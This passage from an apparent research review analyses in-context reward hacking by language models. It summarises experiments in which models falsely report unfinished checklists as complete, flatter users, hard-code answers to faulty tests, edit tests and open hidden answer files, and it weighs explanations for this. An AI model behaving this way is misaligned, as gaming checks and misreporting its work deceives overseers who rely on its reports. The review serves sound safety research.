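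The researchers also varied how much history each role could see, giving the writer and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, GPT-3.5's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because a pair with one and three rounds had more history than a pair with one round each, which still showed a clear gap. The team suspects that a shared history leads writer and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. However, each condition had only 23 essays, so a gap that wasn't significant could still be real. They also never used different models for the two roles, which would be a natural test of their explanation.

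### Retrying when only cheating pays

McKee-Reid and colleagues adapted five tasks from Denison and colleagues, ordered so that the cheating gets progressively worse. The model can cheat by agreeing with a user's philosophical views, overrating bad poems, falsely reporting that a checklist is complete (in two tasks) or, in the last task, rewriting the code that calculates its reward. Denison and colleagues had suggested that the worst of these behaviours might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring.

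Most of the published comparisons use one of the checklist tasks. In it, a user has started an expensive training run and asks the model to confirm that every item on a list was done beforehand. Some items that the model was responsible for are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. Reporting that every item was done earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1.

In 10,240 single attempts, GPT-4o-mini never cheated on this task. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of 1,024 attempts and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. When the models could see their reward, reflect and try again, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of 512 rollouts, and the other models cheated in up to 97% of theirs. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer episodes. No model rewrote its reward code in the rollouts.

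These rollout rates are cumulative. They count every rollout in which the model had cheated by a given episode, so they can't fall. A model that cheated at random on 1% of attempts, and learned nothing from feedback, would have cheated in almost 10% of rollouts by the tenth episode, which is where the longest rollouts described by McKee-Reid and colleagues end. But repetition alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. It didn't cheat in 10,240 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 0.03%, and ten independent attempts would include cheating at most about 0.3% of the time.

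The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Unlike the single attempts, the rollouts included a reward, a request to reflect and a record of the failed attempt. A control group that retried after seeing a meaningless number would help separate these influences.

The behaviours in the results also vary in seriousness. According to the paper's appendix, the model can earn the reward just by falsely claiming that the list is complete, and altering the list goes further by hiding the lie. In some transcripts, the model seemed to be trying to help by completing the unfinished items, even though the prompt ruled that out.

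McKee-Reid and colleagues then asked whether cheating found through reflection affects later training. They used expert iteration, which samples many attempts, keeps those with a high reward and fine-tunes the model on them. This changes the weights, so any cheating it produces is no longer in-context reward hacking. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the first four tasks in order. The successful samples came either from single attempts or from rollouts of up to five episodes, with the same budget of generated text for both. They then gave the trained models single attempts at the last task.

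After training on rollouts, the model rewrote its reward code in two of three runs, though very rarely, and it never did so after training on single attempts. However, only one single-attempt run finished training, compared with two rollout runs, because the others produced too few successful samples. The apparent advantage of reflection therefore depends on a few runs of one small model.

### Comparing correct and faulty feedback

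*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a method for training models to write programs over several attempts, but it also tests for reward hacking by altering the feedback models receive. The researchers took 184 programming problems, each with four public tests and a larger set of hidden ones, and swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each problem. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed. A correct program fails only the faulty tests, so a model that solved the problem on its first attempt always saw a faulty test next.

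The hidden tests were all correct. These are the shares of programs that passed them:

| Revisions so far | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 55.3% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 55.5% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 74.5% | 52.6% | 35.0% |
| 6 | 79.1% | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 34.1% |
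| 8 | 78.1% | 51.2% | 34.7% |

All three models damaged their programs most at the first revision. The quality of Qwen3 8B's programs then stayed about the same, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs kept getting worse. GPT-5's programs alternated between better and worse, because it often changed a correct program to satisfy a faulty test and changed it back when a correct test appeared.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved over successive revisions when the tests were correct. The contrast is also clear for a version of Qwen3 8B trained with COBALT, whose success rate over eight revisions rose from 47% to 57% with correct tests and fell from 47% to 41% with faulty ones. The two sets of problems weren't quite identical, but comparing correct with faulty tests still gives stronger evidence that feedback causes the change than comparing single attempts with rollouts.

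Whether the change amounts to reward hacking is less clear. Ziru Chen and colleagues counted a revision as hacking if the new program passed a faulty test that the previous version had failed and still passed all the correct public tests. By this standard, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each hacked in about a tenth of rollouts, on 30 and 57 problems respectively. For most models, 40% to 70% of the hacking revisions solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. Such a revision may be an attempt to game the tests or to correct an apparent misreading of the problem. Hard-coding the wrong answer for a particular input is more clearly a hack. The team calls this relatively rare, but it made up about half of the 855 hacking revisions by the COBALT-trained Qwen3 8B.

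The original Qwen3 8B had made only 229 such revisions, so the training apparently made it more responsive to bad feedback. Adding faulty tests to the training data reduced the count to 85. This model stayed above its initial success rate through all eight revisions, but it did slightly worse on another set of problems.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding problems whose tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by violating the specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but they could edit the test files. On contradictory versions of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, the agents cheated 33% of the time on average when allowed one submission. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failures, raised this to 38%.

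The five-point rise is a much smaller effect than McKee-Reid and colleagues found, perhaps because these agents could read the tests from the start and had less to discover. It may not even reflect a greater inclination to cheat, since extra submissions also give a flawed cheat more chances to work. Letting agents stop and ask for human help made a bigger difference. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

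### Longer runs of games and programming

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with every earlier game still in the prompt. The models could browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and opening that file counted as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game rollouts. The first hack often came only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this test.

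Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Suppose a model hacks in every game of half its rollouts and in no game of the other half, without any hack influencing the next. Its overall rate would be 50%, and its rate after an earlier hack would be 100%. The late first hacks do suggest that something changes during a rollout, though it may only be that the model finds the file and then knows where to look. Deleting the record of the first hack from the prompt would show whether later hacks depend on it. Roth and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity.

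*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is close to a programming version of the essay experiment. Coding agents worked on 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, and could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted as they revised their code, and in several settings it widened at later steps, especially in the worst tenth of runs. The gap probably overstates deliberate gaming, because it can also come from an honest failure to make the parts fit together. Some cases are hard to explain that way, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

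*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also reports more exploits on longer chains of tasks and on harder tasks. A longer chain gives an agent more opportunities to exploit as well as more context, so this result doesn't show that earlier steps make later exploits more likely. Simple changes to secure the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

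### Instructions and model capability

The effect of instructions varies widely. On contradictory programming-contest problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the SWE-bench problems, similarly stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. In single games, Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models tested but did not eliminate them.

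Recent agents can be much less responsive to prompting. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The evaluators judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

More capable models don't consistently hack more or less than weaker ones. They cheated more in McKee-Reid and colleagues' rollouts. They also generally cheated more on Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench problems, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4 hacked less than GPT-3.5 on the essays, and stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The difference may depend on whether a task has an honest solution, because extra skill helps a model write essays and software that meet the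 real goal but can only help it cheat on an impossible task.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased specification gaming by 32% to 170%. A difference in gaming between two commercial models could therefore come from how their developers trained them as much as from their general ability.

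Like much of the work on cheating by agents, these comparisons measure how often agents cheat but don't change the feedback during a run. The same is true of an often-cited figure that Roth and colleagues note. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in 2025 that o3 had hacked in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

### Measurements across rounds

The following experiments either changed the feedback loop or recorded hacking as it continued:

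| Study | Feedback in the prompt | What the researchers changed or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Pan and colleagues | Results of earlier outputs or actions | Recorded side effects over more rounds |
| Jane Pan and colleagues | A judge's scores and comments | Changed how many earlier rounds each role saw |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | A reward and a request to reflect | Compared rollouts with single attempts |
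| Ziru Chen and colleagues | One failed test after each attempt | Replaced correct tests with faulty ones |
| Zhong and colleagues | Failed tests after a submission | Compared one submission with several, and added a way to stop |
| Roth and colleagues | A record of earlier games | Recorded hacks over ten games |
| Zhao and colleagues | Results of visible tests | Recorded the gap at each step under different search methods |

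Jane Pan, McKee-Reid, Roth, Ziru Chen and their colleagues all report results by round, but none fitted a formula relating hacking to the number of episodes. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted a trend against program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, with considerable scatter.

The existing results would support only a rough first attempt at fitting a curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's decline over eight revisions is fairly smooth, but GPT-5's results alternate, so no steadily falling curve could fit them. McKee-Reid and colleagues' cumulative rates would first need to be converted into the share of remaining rollouts in which the model cheats at each new episode, because a rollout ends when the model succeeds. Even that series would cover at most ten episodes, far fewer than the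 205 shots over which Anil and colleagues measured many-shot jailbreaking.

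## Whether in-context learning theory explains reward hacking

Reward hacking is a harder test of in-context learning theory than many-shot jailbreaking, because the prompt need not contain examples of the bad behaviour. McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist rollouts stopped at the first successful cheat. When a model first cheated on its sixth attempt, its context contained five attempts without cheating, many of them honest reports that the checklist was unfinished. If models simply continued the pattern of their examples, the sixth report should be honest too, and more predictably so than the second.

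So if the model learned to cheat from its prompt, it must have used the scores, and the averaging, regression and Bayesian theories have no term for scores.

In-context reward hacking has four candidate explanations. The model might do a form of reinforcement learning on the attempts in its prompt. It might rank the attempts by score and move its next answer towards the best one, as a theory of in-context alignment proposes. It might find a high-scoring hack through repeated tries, without any learning. Or training might have given it a habit of gaming the score, and a low score or a request to try again triggers that habit.

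### Reinforcement learning inside the prompt

A transformer can be trained to do reinforcement learning without further weight updates, at least on toy tasks. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many small tasks and saved the full history of each run, from the poor early episodes to the skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions improve over each run, predicting them accurately requires predicting what a slightly better player would do next. On a new task, the transformer starts badly and improves from one episode to the next.

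In one of these tasks, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and it can tell that it has reached the goal only from the reward. The method needs a context long enough to span several episodes and training data that shows a learner improving. A transformer trained only on expert play did poorly on a bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

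Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. It learned to explore unfamiliar options without being trained to. They proved that, under some conditions, the transformer's behavior is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which a learner picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

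Posterior sampling predicts that cheating on the checklist task should be rare at first and become more likely with each failure. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that the grader rewards honest reports and 1% sure that it rewards only claims of completion. The first kind of grader mistakenly gives −1 to 5% of honest reports, while the second kind gives −1 to all of them. Each −1 for an honest report then multiplies the odds of the second kind by 20, so its probability rises to 17% after one failure, 80% after two and 99% after three. A posterior sampler would cheat with those probabilities.

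This prediction depends on the model acting to maximise its reward. A model could conclude that the grader rewards lies and still decline to lie. Lee and colleagues' transformer could not make that choice, because they trained it always to choose the action with the highest reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues may have pushed their models in the same direction by telling them, in the system prompt, that they were undergoing reinforcement learning and that helpful, correct answers with nothing harmful in them scored highest. A model that believed this could take a score of −1 as a sign that its honest report was wrong.

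The evidence that language models learn from rewards in this way is mixed. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of an earlier bandit study, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), as negative. Only one prompting strategy worked in that study, and it could not be extended beyond a very simple setting.

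Monea and colleagues had more success with classification. A model predicted a label for each item, received a reward signal indicating whether it was right, and had past predictions in its prompt for the next item. On a task with 77 categories of banking query, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy when each prompt contained a random sample of its earlier correct predictions. Removing or inverting the rewards eliminated almost all of the improvement, so the model was using them.

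But when the prompt simply listed every past guess, right and wrong, the models did not learn effectively. This is a problem for the reinforcement learning explanation, because the checklist prompts contain only failures. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. McKee-Reid and colleagues did ask for a written reflection after each failure, which may explain the different result, but they report no rollouts without one. The tasks also differ in how much a model can learn from a failure. A wrong guess among 77 labels rules out only one of them, whereas a model choosing between reporting that a list is complete and reporting that it isn't has only one option left after a single failure.

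The later paper *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also found that rewards matter. Setting every reward to zero lowered performance, as did shortening the record of past attempts. The paper's curves show the best result so far, which rises with repeated attempts even if nothing is learned. This raises the curves in every condition, so the difference between conditions is still evidence of learning.

### In-context alignment and a wrong critic

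*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for prompts that contain one question, several answers and a score for each answer. The toy task is regression, as in much earlier theory, but the prompt never includes the correct answer. The model has to compare the scores and give more weight to the better answers.

With two answers, let y₁ be the one with the higher score, y₂ the other, and ŷ the model's current answer. One step of gradient descent on a standard loss for ranking moves the model's answer to

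ŷ + 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂)

where η is the step size and β₂ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as ŷ approaches y₁. Wang and colleagues proved that some setting of the weights makes a single attention layer with two heads carry out exactly this step. For N answers, their construction stacks N − 1 transformer blocks with three heads each. Like the earlier constructions for regression, this proves that suitable weights exist, and pretraining need not produce them.

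The formula uses the ranking of the answers but not whether they are true. Suppose the honest answer is 0, the dishonest one is 4, and the model currently answers 2. Then β₂ is a half, and with η = ¼ the model moves to 1 if the critic ranks the honest answer higher and to 3 if it ranks the dishonest one higher. With only two answers, further steps eventually move the model past the higher-ranked one, because β₂ never reaches zero. The theory therefore allows a model to end up with a more extreme answer than any in its prompt.

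Wang and colleagues treat a wrong critic as a source of noise. When they replaced some scores with random numbers in toy experiments, the model's errors grew. On questions that test for social bias, the language model Vicuna 7B likewise gained less from self-correction when its critic was less accurate. Random mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so they mostly slow learning down. Reward hacking needs a critic whose mistakes do. The theorem implies, without any adjustment, that such a critic steers the model towards the kind of answer it favours, though Wang and colleagues present the theory as an explanation of how models improve.

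The theory fits the essay experiment reasonably well, because the judge's scores differed between drafts. It fits the checklist experiment much less well, because every failed attempt earned −1 and the model had nothing to rank. Wang and colleagues leave out equal scores for simplicity and suggest grouping tied answers, but if all the answers tie, there is only one group. Their theory therefore predicts no movement towards cheating in the experiment that showed it most clearly. It could apply to McKee-Reid and colleagues' flattery tasks, where the reward varies by degree.

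Written criticism also worked much better than a numerical score for Vicuna. That would help explain why reflection matters, but the theorem covers only numerical scores. Vicuna benefited from up to three rounds of correction with an accurate critic, but its performance began to decline after about one round when it relied on its own criticism.

### Selection without learning

An imperfect score can produce hacking even if the model learns nothing from it. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n independent answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the score used for picking with a second "gold" score that stood in for real quality. For best-of-n, they fitted

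gold gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection has shifted the answers from what the model normally writes. (The α and β here are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) The measure equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, real quality peaks at about 150 answers and then declines, while the score used for picking keeps rising. Ten answers would still be well short of the peak.

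The gap between the two scores was about as large for big models as for small ones, so if selection explained in-context reward hacking, model size should make little difference. But McKee-Reid and colleagues found that capability had a strong effect. Training the scoring model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest gold gain rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

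Selection doesn't explain the essay experiment well, because Jane Pan and colleagues replaced each draft with the next one regardless of its score. They suspect that the writer and the judge, which are the same model, steer the essay towards flaws that both overlook. But the second judge, which saw no history, didn't overrate GPT-3.5's essays, and it should have if they had come to exploit fixed flaws in the judge.

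The inflation therefore seems to come largely from the history's effect on the judge. The judge sees a draft that follows its own advice, along with the scores it gave earlier. If those scores have been rising, an ordinary in-context learner might continue the pattern. The essay result would then be closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning, with the judge as the learner. There was no clear gap when the judge saw more history than the writer, which counts against this explanation, but only weakly because there were so few essays.

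### What repeated trying can produce

The checklist experiment does involve selection, because each rollout stops at the first success. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The single-attempt rates limit how much of the cheating in rollouts this could explain. For each result, the table gives a 95% upper limit on the rate per attempt and what ten independent attempts at that rate would produce.

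| Model | Cheated in single attempts | Highest plausible rate per attempt | Cheated at least once in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10,240 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% of 1,024 | 0.6% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 1.1% of 256 | 3% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of 512 rollouts, or about ten. Repeated attempts alone would produce at most one or two such rollouts on average, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in 100,000. To reach the highest reported figure, 97%, each of ten independent attempts would need a success rate of about 30%. McKee-Reid and colleagues list no single-attempt rate for o1-preview, the most capable model they tested, so the same check isn't possible for that model.

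Something about the rollouts therefore raised the chance of cheating, but the calculation doesn't show what. A constant chance of 0.2% per attempt would also give about 2% after ten attempts. If the request to reflect raised the chance to 0.2% and it then stayed constant, the model would not be learning from round to round. In-context reinforcement learning predicts that the chance keeps rising among the rollouts still running. All 512 checklist rollouts began from the same task prompt, so another scenario might give a different rate.

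### A habit acquired in training

Ziru Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training changes how models respond to faulty feedback. After they trained R1-Distill 8B to write programs using correct tests, its hacking revisions on problems with faulty tests rose from 61 to 196. Qwen3 8B showed a larger rise, and more than half of it came from hard-coding wrong answers. Its hard-coding revisions rose from 73 to 435, but fell to 15 when the training data also included faulty tests. Training rewarded programs that passed the tests, and the models seem to have learned to satisfy whichever test they were shown.

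GPT-5's behaviour in the same experiment also looks more like a habit than like learning from its history. It switched back and forth between programs, producing 879 hacking revisions in 294 rollouts, or about three per rollout. A learner that used the whole history should have detected the contradiction and settled on one program.

A habit alone doesn't explain the checklist results, since the models almost never cheated on their first attempt. The low score or the request to reflect would have to trigger the habit. That explanation is close to in-context reinforcement learning, which is also a disposition that training produces. But a habit might respond to any low score in the same way, whereas a learning algorithm's next action depends on which earlier actions earned which scores.

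This is hard to test on commercial models because their training is mostly secret. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, because they came out before reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became routine. In newer models, hacking might be left over from that kind of training. McKee-Reid and colleagues' comparison of models has the same problem, because OpenAI had trained o1-preview and o1-mini with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

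Trained habits also vary between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning, the tendency to hack spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found only a "light drive" to use hacks after reinforcement learning. The trained models had many context-specific strategies, sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts, and hacked less consistently outside coding. If habits are usually this narrow, a habit learned from programming tests is a doubtful explanation for lying about a checklist.

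### The missing controls

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by editing the history in the model's context. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the chance of hacking on the next attempt, assuming the request to reflect stays in the prompt.

| Change to the history | In-context reinforcement learning | In-context alignment | Selection | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
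| Delete the earlier attempts and scores | Falls | Falls | No change | No change if the request is the trigger |
| Swap in another model's attempts and their true scores | Little change | Little change | No change | Little change |
| Replace the scores with random numbers | Falls | Falls | No change | No change if the request is the trigger |
| Give every attempt the same low score | Can still rise | No movement | No change | Rises if a low score is the trigger |

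Existing studies have done parts of this. Jane Pan and colleagues varied the history in the essay experiment. Monea and colleagues removed and inverted the rewards, but on harmless classification tasks. Ziru Chen and colleagues falsified the feedback and showed that models respond to its content, which counts against selection as the only explanation. Their result is compatible with both a habit of satisfying the latest test and learning from the whole record.

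McKee-Reid and colleagues do not report testing the checklist tasks with the earlier attempts deleted, the reward falsified, or another model's attempts substituted. Deleting the earlier attempts while keeping the reflection prompt would show whether the hacking depends on them, and falsifying the reward would show whether the model uses it. Substituting another model's attempts would be most useful in the essay experiment, where it would test whether the shared history causes the hacking. All these experiments can be run by editing prompts, without new training.

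### Whether anyone named the failure in advance

Theorists had the necessary ideas well before the experiments. RL², a 2016 method that Laskin and colleagues use as a comparison, trained networks to adapt to rewards across episodes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the one its developers used. This related worry concerns an objective stored in the weights, whereas in-context reward hacking involves a score supplied in the prompt.

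By October 2022, Laskin and colleagues had shown that a transformer could improve its rewards in context, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the effects of optimising an imperfect score. Together, these results imply that a model optimising such a score in context could game it. No published statement of that conclusion has been found from before February 2024, when Alexander Pan and colleagues described the failure along with their experiments. In the grid task that Laskin and colleagues used, the agent earned reward only by reaching the goal, so it could not raise its score without doing so.

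Wang and colleagues' theory appeared in May 2024, three months after that first report but before the essay and checklist experiments. It partly predicted the essay result, since its formula implies that a biased critic will mislead a model. But it predicts only the direction of the effect, and it was developed to explain successful self-correction. When Wang and colleagues used self-correction as a defence, having Vicuna 7B check its own answers cut one jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 1%.

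The clearest expectation on record before the checklist experiments came from Denison and colleagues, who suggested in June 2024 that models might not discover the worst of these behaviours by exploring. Four months later, McKee-Reid and colleagues' results contradicted this for the checklists, but not for reward tampering by models without further training.
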